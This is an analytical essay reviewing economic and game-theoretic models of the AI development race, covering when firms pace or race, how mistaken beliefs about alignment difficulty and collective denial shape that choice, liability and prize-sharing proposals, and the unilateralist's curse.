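Each firm picks a speed between 0, a pause, and 1, a full race. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm's AI stays within what safety research can handle. Once it goes beyond that point, a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits can happen at any moment. Until a disaster happens, a firm's profits grow at rate α as its own AI advances at full speed and shrink at rate β as its rival's does, with α larger than β.

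Suppose the firms are level and exactly at the safe limit. If both pace, their profits grow at g(α − β). If both race, their profits grow at α − β, but they face a hazard that may rise as the race goes on. Fudenberg and Koh summarize it with an "effective hazard", λ, the constant hazard that would make racing worth just as much. Racing adds (1 − g)(α − β) to the growth of profits and costs λ. Both firms therefore do better by pacing whenever

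λ > (1 − g)(α − β).

In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1, g is one half, λ is 0.9, and the firms discount future profits at a rate of 3. Because λ is above the cutoff of 0.5, pacing should be worth more than racing. Per unit of current profit, pacing forever is worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.40 and racing forever is worth 1/(3 − 1 + 0.9) = 0.34.

That doesn't guarantee that the firms will pace. When both slow down, each gives up some growth of its own but gains from its rival's slower progress. A leader that slows down alone, against a rival that will never stop racing, gives up the growth without that gain. Racing therefore remains an equilibrium up to a higher cutoff, (1 − g)α, which is 1 in this example. Fudenberg and Koh show that a firm with a small lead earns 0.3396 if it paces until its rival catches up and then races again, slightly less than the 0.3448 it earns by racing immediately.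 A firm that is level or behind has even less reason to slow down alone, because its rival's AI will create the danger anyway.

With these numbers, racing is the only equilibrium if the effective hazard is below 0.5. Between 0.5 and 1, the firms may end up either racing or pacing, depending on what each expects the other to do. Above 1, pacing is an equilibrium and racing isn't.

Both firms know the hazard in this model, so applying it to mistaken beliefs is an inference. It is a fairly safe one if the firms share the same mistake and never correct it, since they would then behave just as they would if the mistake were true. Suppose the real hazard is 0.9 but both firms believe it is 0.4. They value racing at 0.42, more than the 0.40 from pacing, so an agreement to pace would collapse. Racing is actually worth 0.34 to them. They have made themselves worse off purely in terms of profit, before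 anyone counts the harm to the rest of the world. (Fudenberg and Koh note that firms which cared about that harm would find pacing easier to sustain.)

A milder underestimate can still do damage if firms keep their best models hidden. In another version of the model, neither firm sees its rival's progress until the rival deploys it, after a fixed lag, so a firm that secretly races can build a lead before anyone responds. Assuming a constant hazard and the other numbers above, Fudenberg and Koh's formula implies that pacing can survive a lag of up to 0.61 units of time if the firms believe the hazard is 0.9, but only 0.09 if they believe it is 0.6. At 0.6 the firms would still prefer pacing to racing, but cheating is much more tempting. Fudenberg and Koh suggest using outside evaluators inside the firms to shorten the lag. This would matter most for firms that saw only a moderate danger, because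 pacing can survive any lag if firms believe the hazard is above the higher cutoff.

### Trust and slow news

In Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a firm that stops cannot restart. The firms race at full speed until they choose to stop, and once both have stopped there is no further danger. If each can see immediately when the other stops, neither develops the technology past the point where the hazard outweighs the proportional gain in profit from going further. That point comes earlier when the hazard is higher.

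This gives a simple way to measure the effect of optimism. If profits grow exponentially, as in the previous model, and the hazard doubles with every year of development, two firms that think the hazard is half its true size will stop exactly one year too late. By then the hazard is twice the level at which they meant to stop.

If firms are slow to notice when a rival stops, the one that stops first loses ground until the other follows. In the paper's worked example, the hazard is 1, and racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium if noticing takes more than 15 units of time on average. Putting a believed hazard of 0.6 into the same formula lowers the limit to 7. Above the limit, the firms could still reach a better equilibrium in which both stop, but that outcome is no longer guaranteed.

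Distrust is worse, because it can eliminate the better equilibrium. *Racing to Ruin* models distrust as each firm's suspicion that its rival is a type that will never stop, whatever happens. Suppose noticing takes two units of time on average and the example's other numbers stay the same. If each firm puts the chance that its rival is reasonable below about 9 percent, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Between 9 and 17 percent, reasonable firms might stop at once or might race forever. Above 17 percent, a firm has good reason to stop first if it expects its rival to hold out, so endless races become rare. At 50 percent, the chance that two reasonable firms race forever is below 5 percent.

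These firms need very little trust because the danger is so great that a successful joint stop is worth far more than racing. If they believe the hazard is 0.6 instead of 1, the level of trust below which every equilibrium ends in disaster rises from 9 percent to about 38 percent. This calculation again assumes that the firms act on their mistaken estimate as if it were true. The pattern makes sense because a firm that stops first is betting that its rival will stop too, and it has less reason to take that bet when it sees less danger.

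Faster news doesn't always help. If firms plan to stop on the same date, each may be tempted to keep going a little longer until it has confirmed that the other stopped, and when news travels fast, a firm loses little by doing this. With trust at about 8 percent, the plan to stop together fails if the average delay in news is cut below 2.3 units of time. Stopping first instead becomes worthwhile only when the delay falls below about 0.56.

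### When pessimism prolongs a race

So far, "pessimist" has meant someone who thinks that AI beyond the reach of safety research is very likely to cause a disaster. But alignment may also be hard in the sense that safety research is slow, and in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* this kind of difficulty has the opposite effect.

The reason is that pacing means advancing only as fast as safety research does. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and a safety speed of 0.5, the firms can sustain pacing. If they think the safety speed is only 0.05, pacing is almost a standstill. The hazard above which they prefer pacing then rises from 0.5 to 0.95, so only racing remains an equilibrium. An executive who thinks alignment would take two more years might be willing to wait for it, while one who thinks it would take fifty might race and hope to be lucky. The model's firms care only about their own profits,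 and a government that cared about extinction would presumably weigh a fifty-year wait differently.

Racers may also discover too late how hard alignment is. If AI is already far ahead of safety research, the leader in this model keeps racing, even when pacing would be possible with a smaller gap. A long pause would mean giving up growth while still facing the existing danger.

The conclusion of *Racing to Ruin* describes a similar effect when risk persists after both firms have stopped. Stopping then prevents only the extra hazard that further development would add. A firm with a discount rate of r stops when the proportional gain in profit from further development falls below λ′/(r + λ), where λ is the current hazard and λ′ is how fast it would increase. Suppose r is 0.1, the hazard is 0.1 a year, and further development raises the hazard by 0.04 and profits by 15 percent each year. The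 threshold is 20 percent, so the firm stops. If the hazard were 0.2 higher at every stage, the threshold would be 10 percent and the firm would continue. A firm that will probably be destroyed anyway has less future to protect, which Fudenberg and Koh call a "nothing left to lose" effect.

How much weight to give this depends on whether racers can undo what they have done. A company can withdraw a model it finds dangerous, at least before the model escapes its control, but neither paper models that option. If firms had it, a pause would remove the existing danger, and pessimists would have more reason to stop. Still, optimism about alignment can make racers speed up or slow down. Those who underestimate how likely a disaster is will race harder, but in these models a racer may slow down because it overestimates how fast safety research will progress.

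### When the catastrophe cancels out

David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* is the most direct challenge to the idea that underestimating the danger drives the race. In its model, a catastrophe that both sides bear cancels out of the decision to race. A racer close to finishing must decide whether to deploy its AI now or let its rival do so.

Suppose an aligned AGI is worth 100 to whoever deploys it and nothing to the other side. Deploying an AGI costs 10, and there is a 50 percent chance that it is misaligned and causes a catastrophe in which each side loses 200. A racer that deploys expects 50 − 100 − 10 = −60. If it lets the rival deploy, it expects −100, because it faces the same risk of catastrophe with no chance of the prize. It therefore deploys, although it expects to be worse off than if nobody had built AGI.

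Doubling the loss from a catastrophe to 400 changes these figures to −160 and −200. Deploying is still better by 40, and a racer that thought the loss would be 20, or 20 million, would make the same choice.

In general, if V is the value of the prize, I the cost of deployment and π the chance that the AI is aligned, a racer in a winner-take-all contest deploys once V exceeds I/π, which is 20 here. Deployment is worthwhile in its own right only if V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π, which is 220, where D is the cost of the catastrophe to each side. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". It grows as D increases, because D raises the threshold at which deployment is worthwhile but doesn't affect the one at which racers deploy.

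But π, the chance of alignment, doesn't cancel the way the size of the catastrophe does. A racer that thinks alignment is easy overestimates π. If it believes π is 90 percent instead of 50, it deploys once the prize is worth 11 instead of 20. This makes little practical difference if the prize is enormous, because even an extreme pessimist would deploy. A racer that expects a prize of 1,000 will deploy as long as it believes π is above 1 percent.

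How a racer compares itself with its rival can matter a great deal. If it thinks its own AI would be aligned with probability π₁ and its rival's with probability π₂, then deploying first has an extra benefit of D(π₁ − π₂), where D is the harm from a catastrophe. Tan calls this benefit the "saviour premium". For a racer that gives itself 60 percent and its rival 40, the premium is 40 if D is 200 and 400 if D is 2,000. In this case, a larger catastrophe makes the racer more eager to deploy first. Tan thinks the leaders of Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI have all justified racing along these lines. Such a developer may believe that alignment is extremely hard, and its convenient belief would instead be that it is better at alignment than everyone else.

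Tan also argues that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI disaster, would not slow the race, and might speed it up if each racer blamed the other's poor safety. He treats a warning shot as news about how bad a catastrophe would be. It seems at least as likely that people would learn from it that misalignment is more probable than they thought, which would lower π and raise the threshold for deployment. If the prize were large enough, though, the racers would still carry on, as Tan argues.

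### What divides the two results

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the American research organization RAND, offers a simple model that shows where the disagreement comes from. Two countries each choose whether to develop AGI at a baseline pace or accelerate by cutting back on safety. Exactly one gets there first. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared loss c, which represents the risk of catastrophe.

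Suppose finishing first is worth 100 and finishing second is worth 20. Countries moving at the same pace are equally likely to win, and a country that accelerates alone wins 75 percent of the time. One country's expected payoffs are then:

| | Rival stays at baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at baseline | 60 | 40 − c |
| Accelerate | 80 − c | 60 − c |

If the rival stays at baseline, accelerating adds 20 to a country's expected prize and subtracts c from its payoff. A country therefore prefers to hold back if it believes c is 30, but to accelerate if it believes c is 10. In the second case, the situation becomes a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. So if both governments underestimate the danger, they can make an avoidable race unavoidable.

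If the rival accelerates, however, c appears in both payoffs and cancels, so the country accelerates whatever it believes about the danger. This is Tan's result. He attributes the difference to timing. Abraham and colleagues describe a choice made before the race begins, while in his model the race is under way and the rival will accelerate regardless. But timing matters less than whether holding back can still reduce the danger, as it can in the RAND model if both countries hold back.

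In the basic model, a team's own precautions make its own victory safer, so its belief about alignment difficulty affects its choice even if it has no hope of an agreement. For a large company that can decide how much testing to do before a release, the basic model seems more realistic than one in which teams only choose whether to race. This is a reason to think that perceived difficulty usually matters.

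Accurate beliefs don't guarantee restraint in the RAND model either. Even if both countries believe c is 30, mutual acceleration remains an equilibrium, and each needs assurance that the other will hold back. Abraham and colleagues therefore emphasize "shared perceptions" of the risk and ways to verify what the other side is doing. Their model assumes that the countries agree about the danger, and they list differing perceptions among its limitations.

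Restraint can also hold in their version with repeated choices, where AGI may or may not arrive in each round and countries earn something from ordinary AI in the meantime. Suppose both believe c is only 10, so that accelerating alone gains a net 10 if AGI arrives. If the chance of arrival is 20 percent per round, mutual restraint can still hold as long as the baseline pace earns at least 2.5 more per round than accelerating alone does. If the chance is 50 percent, the difference must be at least 10. A racer's belief about alignment is therefore more likely to be decisive when the racer thinks AGI is close. Restraint here depends on careful development being more profitable in the short run, which might be true if customers punish unreliable products but is hardly certain.

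*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post from August 2026, calculates how dangerous AI must seem before the racers could choose restraint. In its model, a side that expects its rival to hold back gains W if it builds an aligned superintelligence and loses D if the AI escapes control. It prefers to hold back too if it thinks the probability of losing control is above W/(W + D). For a side that considers losing control nine times as bad as winning is good, this threshold is 10 percent. Below the threshold, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Above it, the race is a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to. The threshold doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose to the rival.

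An underestimate changes the game only if it moves a racer's estimate of the chance of disaster below the crossover. With a crossover of 10 percent, lowering the estimate from 20 to 5 percent makes cooperation impossible, but lowering it from 60 to 20 percent doesn't. If disaster is 99 times as bad as winning is good, the crossover is only 1 percent, and a racer would need to be very optimistic to fall below it. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) also argues that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. It says the assumptions that make racing look attractive, a decisive military advantage and states that put survival first, also imply that the race is extremely dangerous. On this view, a government that accepts the argument for racing but thinks the race is fairly safe has missed an implication of its own assumptions.

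### Liability and prize-sharing

Tan proposes two ways to change the incentives, and mistaken beliefs affect them very differently. In his example with a 50 percent chance of alignment, a planner who counted the harm to both sides would wait until AGI was worth 420. One way to make racers wait that long is to impose a private penalty on whoever deploys a misaligned AI. The penalty doesn't cancel out, because only the deployer pays it. It must be twice the harm the catastrophe does to each side, or 400, to reproduce the planner's threshold.

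The penalty is least effective on the racers who most need deterring, because they think alignment is easy and don't expect to be penalized. If they believe the chance of alignment is 90 percent when it is really 50, they expect a penalty of only 40 on average, and they will deploy once the prize is worth about 56.

The alternative is to share the prize, for instance through a treaty that requires the winner to give rivals part of its gains. Guaranteeing the loser about 48 percent of the prize also raises the threshold to 420. With the same mistaken belief, racers now deploy at 233, which is still too early but much later than 56. With an equal split, racers gain no advantage by going first, however easy they think alignment is.

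Tan admits that nobody could post twice the cost of a global catastrophe as collateral. He thinks liability would work best for disasters that people survive, and that even a partial penalty would help. He would also require developers to post the collateral before deployment and forfeit it if they deployed without independent safety certification, even if nothing went wrong. This rule would work better against optimists than his formula, under which developers pay the penalty only when the AI is misaligned, because it would rely on the evaluator's opinion of the AI instead of the developer's. Prize-sharing would be hard to enforce, since a winner with a decisive strategic advantage could refuse to pay, and a rival that expected this would have as much reason to race as before.

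## Why would a racer come to believe that alignment is easy?

An executive who underestimates how hard alignment is could die as a result, along with everyone she cares about. She seems to have more reason than almost anyone to judge the difficulty correctly.

But what happens to a racer depends very little on what she believes. Suppose several companies are racing and the chance of catastrophe is 40 percent. If she stopped, it would fall only to 36 percent, because the others would carry on. She counts a catastrophe as a loss of 100, and giving up her job, her influence and her chance at the prize as a loss of 3. Dread adds a further loss, equal to a twentieth of the loss she expects from catastrophe.

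| | Loss from catastrophe | Cost of stopping | Dread | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the risk and stops | 36 | 3 | 1.8 | 40.8 |
| Knows the risk and carries on | 40 | 0 | 2 | 42 |
| Thinks alignment is easy and carries on | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 |

The mistaken belief leaves her best off, even without counting the added benefits of a clear conscience and investors who prefer to fund optimists. If she were the only developer, stopping would remove the risk, and she would lose 40 instead of 3 by holding the same belief.

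Nobody performs this calculation, since anyone who did would already know the risk. It shows only that a racer would lose very little by fooling herself. A leading lab may have much more influence than the calculation assumes. In Gan's model, when one of three labs slows down alone, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. An executive who could bring that about would lose a lot by wrongly believing that alignment is easy. The argument applies better to a racer in the middle of the pack, or to one that thinks its rivals are unstoppable.

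### A model of denial

*Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) presents an economic model of how people in a joint venture respond to bad news about it. Bénabou had in mind NASA before its two shuttle disasters and banks before the 2008 financial crisis, but the model also applies fairly easily to an AI race.

The model relies on anticipatory utility, the comfort or dread a person feels now about what they expect later. Events happen in this order:

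1. Everyone sees the same news about the venture, which is either good or bad.
2. Each person either accepts bad news or suppresses it, by explaining it away or not thinking about it. Suppressing it may carry a cost, such as stress or the trouble of avoiding certain colleagues.
3. Each person decides whether to press on, according to what they now believe, and meanwhile enjoys or dreads the future they expect.
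4. The results arrive, and they depend on the true state of affairs and on what everybody did.

Suppose five executives each run an AI lab. Before they get news about alignment, they all think there is an 80 percent chance that it will be good. An executive who presses on loses 1. Each lab that presses on also adds 2 to the final payoff of all five executives if alignment is easy, and subtracts 2 from it if alignment is hard. Executives' feelings about the final payoff count for a quarter as much as the payoff itself. Pressing on is worthwhile at the original odds but not after bad news.

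Suppose the news is bad. If the other four accept it and hold back, an executive who also accepts it gets 0. If she suppresses it, she loses 1 by pressing on and eventually another 2 through her own lab's work. In the meantime, she looks forward to a payoff of 10, which is worth 2.5 to her now. Her total is −0.5, so she is slightly better off accepting the news.

Now suppose the other four suppress the news and press on. If she accepts it, she knows that their work is going to cost her 8, and dreading this costs another 2, for a total of −10. If she suppresses it, she will lose 10 in the end and pays 1 to press on. But she enjoys a hopeful view of the future that is worth 1.5, and her total is −9.5. (It is 1.5 and not 2.5 because someone who always suppresses bad news, and knows this about herself, can't fully trust her memory of good news. She falls back on the original 80 percent.)

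| What the other four do | She accepts the news | She suppresses it |
|---|---|---|
| Accept it and hold back | 0 | −0.5 |
| Suppress it and press on | −10 | −9.5 |

The same person with the same evidence therefore accepts the facts in one group but not in the other. Bénabou calls this "mutually assured delusion". When other people's delusions will hurt her, the truth is more painful, so she has more reason to ignore it. If their optimism helped her, as a teammate's confidence might in a football match, the truth would be less painful and she would be more realistic.

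The general conditions are short. Let H be what each person gets if everyone presses on and the news was good, and L the same for bad news, which is negative here. Let w be the share of a person's result that depends on their own choice, c the cost of pressing on, m the cost of suppressing bad news, q the original chance of good news, and a the weight on anticipation. Leaving out the discounting of future payoffs, a group in which everyone faces the facts is stable if

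a ≤ (m + c − wL)/H

and a group in which everyone is in denial is stable if

a ≥ (m + c − wL)/(wL + q(H − L)).

With H at 10, L at −10, w at 0.2 and m at zero, the two limits are 0.21 and 0.30. Someone whose weight on anticipation is below 0.21 always faces the facts, and someone whose weight is above 0.30 never reliably does. Between the two limits, whether someone faces the facts depends on the people around them.

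The first condition shows how a bigger prize could distort belief. If the payoff from everyone succeeding rises from 10 to 14, the executive in the example gains 0.5 by suppressing the news even when the other four accept it. The group can then no longer stay realistic, although nothing about alignment or the evidence has changed. One would expect this pattern if racing caused the distortion.

A bigger disaster helps a realistic group stay realistic but does much less to bring a group out of denial. If the harm when everyone presses on rises from 10 to 12, the advantage of facing the facts among realists grows from 0.5 to 0.9, while the advantage of staying in denial among people already there shrinks only from 0.5 to 0.4. Bénabou finds that, where people's fates are closely tied, worse news can even push a realistic group into denial.

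### From the top down

Within a company, denial passes mostly from leaders to subordinates. A chief executive's decisions largely determine what happens to a junior researcher, so if she ignores bad news, the researcher has a painful truth to avoid. The researcher's delusions have little effect on her, so they give her no comparable reason to change her mind. In Bénabou's model of a two-level hierarchy, the worker is in denial if the manager is consistently in denial, and realistic if the manager is consistently realistic. The worker's attitude influences the manager only when both are partly in denial.

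Unlike flatterers, the subordinates believe what they tell their boss, which makes them useless as a check on her. It also means that a company with a thousand optimistic employees may have little more evidence for its optimism than a company with one.

Dissenters fare badly in such a group. Once people have committed money and effort, a reminder of the bad news can only make them feel worse, so they refuse to listen or work to forget it again. Yet before any news arrives, they would all prefer to belong to a group that faces facts. In the example, each executive's expected payoff is 9.2 in such a group and 6.5 in one that will end up in denial. Part of the difference arises when the news is good, because people who know they suppress bad news doubt good news and enjoy it less. Bénabou uses this reversal to explain why organisations protect whistle-blowers in advance and then resent them.

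His evidence that sensible people behave this way comes partly from experiments and partly from finance. In the experiments, people took in bad news about their own intelligence less fully than good news. In finance, the mid-level managers who packaged mortgages into securities misjudged the market with their own homes too. Compared with property lawyers or analysts who covered other industries, they bought more often when prices were highest and took longer to sell. Banks that issued these securities kept many of them and suffered huge losses. The banks' analysts understood well what a fall in house prices would do, but thought one very unlikely. If the people selling these securities had known they were worthless, they would have kept their own money out of them.

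Denial about AI might look like that last case. An executive could describe in detail how a misaligned system would escape, fund research on the problem, and still greatly underestimate the chance of it happening.

### Where an AI race differs

Bénabou's model fits an AI race in several ways. He concludes that collective denial is most likely around new and complex technologies with a large upside and an unlikely but disastrous downside, and among people who can't easily escape the consequences of one another's judgment. AI researchers can change jobs more easily than most people, but changing jobs wouldn't protect them from a global catastrophe. Evidence about alignment is also easier to explain away than a balance sheet, so people can suppress it with little effort.

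The example's prize fits a winner-take-all race less well. Every lab in the example benefits when another lab succeeds, whereas in a race a rival's success is a loss. Denial still spreads in the same way, because that depends on the harm other people do when the news is bad. But denial offers less comfort, because if a prize of 20 goes to one of five equal racers, each can expect only 4 when the news is good. With this smaller expected prize, the executive in the example does better by 0.7 to face the facts, even when the other four are in denial.

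She would return to denial if she thought she had a 40 percent chance of winning the prize of 20, because the good case would then be worth 8 to her, and denial requires only 7.5. A racer therefore gets much more comfort from believing that alignment is easy if it also overrates its own chances. For a racer that expects to lose, easy alignment mainly means that the rival will take everything.

Someone can suppress bad news without becoming more optimistic. In this model, a person who always suppresses it, and knows she does, stays at her initial estimate of 80 percent. Someone who suppresses it only sometimes can become more hopeful, because she has better reason to trust a memory of good news. If she suppresses it half the time, such a memory raises her estimate to 89 percent. People unaware of their habits can end up certain. But in a group that is wholly in denial, people who know their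 own habits stay at 80 percent. This last case fits a racer that still thinks alignment is manageable after several alarming test results better than one that grows more confident as it nears the finish.

Finally, Bénabou shows that the contagion doesn't depend on anticipatory feelings such as dread, which matters because companies and governments don't feel dread, and the people who run them may care more about the next funding round. In a version of the model where people prefer to find out later, the same contagion arises because each person's ignorance adds to the risks that others would learn about if they looked. A lab that puts off a test because it would rather not know the result fits this version, even if nobody there has forgotten anything.

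### A little optimism costs the optimist almost nothing

Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker's *Optimal Expectations* (2005) starts from the same trade-off but has no bad news to suppress. In its model, people hold whatever beliefs best balance the pleasure of anticipation against the poor decisions that follow from being wrong. The central result is that some optimism nearly always makes people better off. A slightly optimistic belief leads to a decision close to the best one, so it does very little harm, while the pleasure of expecting a better future grows in proportion to the error.

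For example, suppose a racer gains 0.2 units of comfort for each percentage point by which it overrates its chance of success, and the resulting worse decisions do harm equal to 0.01 times the square of the error. An error of 10 points brings 2 units of comfort and 1 of harm. At 20 points the comfort and harm are equal, and at 40 the harm is twice the comfort. Such a racer would be somewhat too hopeful, but never wildly so. In Bénabou's model, by contrast, a person who cares little about anticipation is completely realistic, and a small change in circumstances can tip a whole group into denial.

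In a race, mild optimism about alignment mostly harms other people. In the first example of the basic race model, two teams settle on precautions of 0.5 and each expects a payoff of 0.25. If optimism leads one team to cut its precautions to 0.4, its own expected payoff falls by only about 0.01, so the team is still better off if the comfort of being optimistic is worth more than that to it. Its rival's expected payoff falls by about 0.05, and the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 56 percent.

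This seems a more plausible account of a competent AI company than outright denial. People at the company only have to resolve each doubtful question slightly in its favor, without ignoring any plain warning. If this account is right, racers will also be most accurate where their own mistakes would hurt them most. A lab would probably judge better whether its chatbot will embarrass it next month than whether some AI in the industry will escape control in three years.

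### Could the mistake help a racer win?

A false belief might also help a racer because of how rivals react to it. Aviad Heifetz, Chris Shannon and Yossi Spiegel, in *What to Maximize If You Must* (2007), proved that in almost every game, a player can gain from some distortion in how it sees its own payoffs, because opponents change their play in response. In a game of chicken, for example, a driver is more likely to swerve if they know their opponent can't be frightened. Similarly, a racer convinced that alignment is easy has in effect committed itself to speed, and its rivals may give up.

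That depends on whether rivals would give up or speed up. In the two-team race just described, they would speed up. If one team is known to be committed to precautions of 0.4, its rival's best reply is to cut its own from 0.5 to about 0.47, and the committed team's expected payoff falls from 0.25 to about 0.23. If the team is known to be committed to 0.6 instead, the rival's best reply is to raise its precautions to about 0.56. The committed team's expected payoff then rises to 0.28, and the chance of disaster falls to 42 percent. So in this race a team would benefit from overestimating how hard alignment is, provided that the other team could see that it did.

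Boldness helps a racer more when its rival is frightened enough to quit. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state that considers a catastrophe more than about nine times as bad as winning is good will pause even if its rival races. A rival known to be blind to the danger would then be the only one still racing, but if both sides tried this, neither would pause.

Dominic Johnson and James Fowler's *The Evolution of Overconfidence* (2011) is often cited here, though it concerns a different mistake. In their model, two contestants can each claim a resource, and neither is sure how strong the other is. If both claim it, they fight, which harms both, and the stronger one takes it. If only one claims it, that contestant gets it without a fight. When the resource is valuable enough relative to the harm from fighting, contestants who overestimate their own strength do well because they don't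 give up resources that they could have won or that nobody else was going to claim.

This model concerns overconfidence about winning, which can support optimism about alignment but isn't the same thing. In the model, overconfidence stops being an advantage when fighting is very harmful, as it is in a race that may end in catastrophe for both sides. An evolutionary argument also needs many contests so that the bold can multiply, and there may be only one race to superintelligence. Earlier contests in business and politics may have put bold people in charge of it, but that would be a selection effect. On the whole, the comfort of believing that alignment is easy seems a much stronger reason to expect racers to underestimate its difficulty than any strategic advantage of the belief.

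### Other beliefs that would do

The main problem with all these theories is that a racer looking for an excuse can find many others that don't require underestimating how hard alignment is. Suppose the executive from the start of this section accepts that the chance of catastrophe is 40 percent. If she persuades herself that stopping would lower it only to 39.9 percent instead of 36, she will see no reason to stop. If she persuades herself that a worse company would take her place and raise it to 44 percent, she will think stopping is wrong.

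People who work on AI seem to use both arguments. Samin, a critic of Anthropic, writes in *Mikhail Samin's Shortform* that dozens of its staff work on making its models more capable because they think the world is better off with Anthropic at the frontier, and that they wouldn't do the same work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. If he is right, they keep doing this work because of a belief about their employer, since believing that alignment was easy would have made any of the three companies acceptable.

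The belief that one has to race can also be convenient. The research group AI Impacts argues that going fast isn't clearly in a racer's interest, even a selfish one's. Everyone involved may have misjudged what they stand to gain, and how hard they race isn't evidence that they judged it correctly. Resignation can be convenient too, because people who think nothing can be done need not feel any duty to act. *Groupthink* (2009), an earlier version of Bénabou's paper, also accounts for groups that sink into fatalism together.

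Believing that rivals will do it anyway relieves the executive's guilt but not her fear, since she still thinks she has a 40 percent chance of dying. Believing that alignment is easy relieves both. Someone driven mostly by fear would therefore be drawn to optimism about alignment, which someone who mostly wants a clear conscience wouldn't need.

Some excuses for racing are also easier to believe than others. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) rebuts the claim that AI company leaders warn of catastrophe as a marketing trick. He points out that the leaders who now give these warnings were giving them before they had companies, and in many cases before they worked in the industry. This history suggests that they would find it easier to believe they were the right people to deal with the danger than to believe alignment was easy. They could reach the first belief just by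 taking their own warnings seriously, whereas the second would mean disowning what they had said for years. They could still come to underestimate the difficulty of alignment, though, because a person can go on calling a risk terrible while her private estimate of it falls from 40 percent to 15.

### Should careful companies stay in the race?

Some alignment researchers think this kind of reasoning has corrupted their own field. They say that people who joined AI companies to make AI safer helped build the systems they were afraid of, and justified each step by what someone else would otherwise have done. Nobody can check that justification, because it concerns events that never happened, and several companies can use it about one another at the same time. People also stand to gain money, status and influence if they conclude that they should keep building, and clever people are good at finding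 arguments for that conclusion.

In the autumn of 2026, Scott Alexander argued the opposite in an essay called *Against SURA*. SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", is his label for the view that careful companies should stop regardless of what their rivals do and that their worried employees should quit. Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes the argument before attacking it in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Alexander's first choice, Plan A, is a global pause. He thinks a pause probably won't happen, and that a large share of the futures in which humanity survives involve Plan C, his name for what is left without one. He argues that survival under Plan C depends on whether the leading companies care about alignment, so driving the careful ones out would sacrifice that chance.

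In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin objects that Plan C amounts to saying that powerful AI is dangerous, we are the good guys, and so we should build it first. He finds this hard to tell apart in practice from the openly nationalistic case for racing, whatever the difference in tone. Alexander replies that he has repeatedly put a mutual pause first and a pause among the most careful companies second (part of his reply appears in Pace's *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, 2026).

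Neither side can settle this by pointing to motives. The argument for staying may be correct even though it is convenient for people with jobs at AI companies. The critics have motives too, since someone who turned down a fortune to stay out of the industry would not want to learn that this was a mistake. Mowshowitz thinks anyone building something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason, but he accepts Alexander's point that many of the good outcomes may come without a global pause.

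He also lists the assumptions that Alexander thinks his opponents need, including that alignment is close to hopeless under Plan C. This assumption matters because how important it is who wins depends on how hard alignment is, though the two questions looked separate. Suppose a careful company would succeed in aligning its AI 60 percent of the time and a careless one 40 percent. A win by the careful company then raises the chance of success by 20 percentage points, which might justify a lot of racing. If alignment is so hard that the figures are 3 and 2 percent, the gain is one point, and racing also uses up time in which somebody might have improved both figures. If alignment is so easy that the figures are 99 and 98 percent, the gain is again one point, and it hardly matters who wins.

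"We are the safest hands" therefore works best as an argument for someone who thinks alignment is hard enough to need special care but easy enough for special care to suffice. That belief is convenient for a racer, who could arrive at it by underestimating the problem somewhat while sincerely describing it as very hard. The argument "Rivals will do it anyway" works at any level of difficulty.

In practice the excuses also occur together. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, sides with Alexander, arguing that companies need a lead and some market power before they can afford to spend more on monitoring or to delay when something looks risky. He also says AI has no realistic way to kill everyone within the next three years. An AI company sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent of it. The argument about leads would stand without the reassurance about timing.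 But a person who accepts both has less reason to examine either one closely, and an observer can't easily tell which one that person is relying on.

A racer's beliefs about its rivals may be easier to test. Irving (2026) argues in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that Alexander attacked the weakest kind of pause. In the version Irving defends, one company stops its frontier training runs on terms it sets itself, moves the staff to alignment and product work, and resumes if nobody follows. A company that says its rivals would never stop could test that claim this way by accepting a limited delay. Irving concedes that the evidence would be ambiguous and that companies don't usually act on such evidence. A company that wanted to keep racing could easily read its rivals' hesitation as a refusal.

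## Could optimists lead the race without anyone fooling themselves?

Optimists can lead the race without any motivated reasoning. Suppose every developer reads the evidence about alignment as honestly as it can. The evidence is thin, so they will still disagree, and some will underestimate the danger. If those developers are the most likely to go ahead, or the fastest once they do, optimists will lead the race.

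### The lowest estimate decides

Suppose five companies could each release a powerful AI, and the true chance that it would cause a disaster is 30 percent. All five want what is best for the world and agree that a release is worthwhile only if that chance is below 20 percent. Their estimates are right on average but have random errors with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, so about two thirds of estimates fall between 20 and 40 percent. Each company has a 16 percent chance of estimating the risk at below 20 percent and going ahead. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 58 percent with five companies and 82 percent with ten.

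*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this the unilateralist's curse. The example puts percentages on the paper's model, in which nobody is selfish and the estimates are neither too high nor too low on average. The average of the five estimates would probably be close to 30 percent, but the outcome depends on the lowest, which is typically about 18 percent.

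If the true danger were 40 percent, the chance that at least one of the five went ahead would be only 11 percent. The curse therefore matters most when errors are large compared with the gap between the true danger and the acceptable one. Alignment seems to be such a case, because informed people disagree so widely about it. In the model, errors are independent, but AI companies read the same papers and hire one another's staff. If all five made the same error, they would either all go ahead or all hold back, and the chance of their going ahead would be the same as for a single company.

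The same arithmetic applies to a pause that works only if every company joins. If each company joins only when it estimates the danger of continuing at above 20 percent, the five-company pause fails 58 percent of the time.

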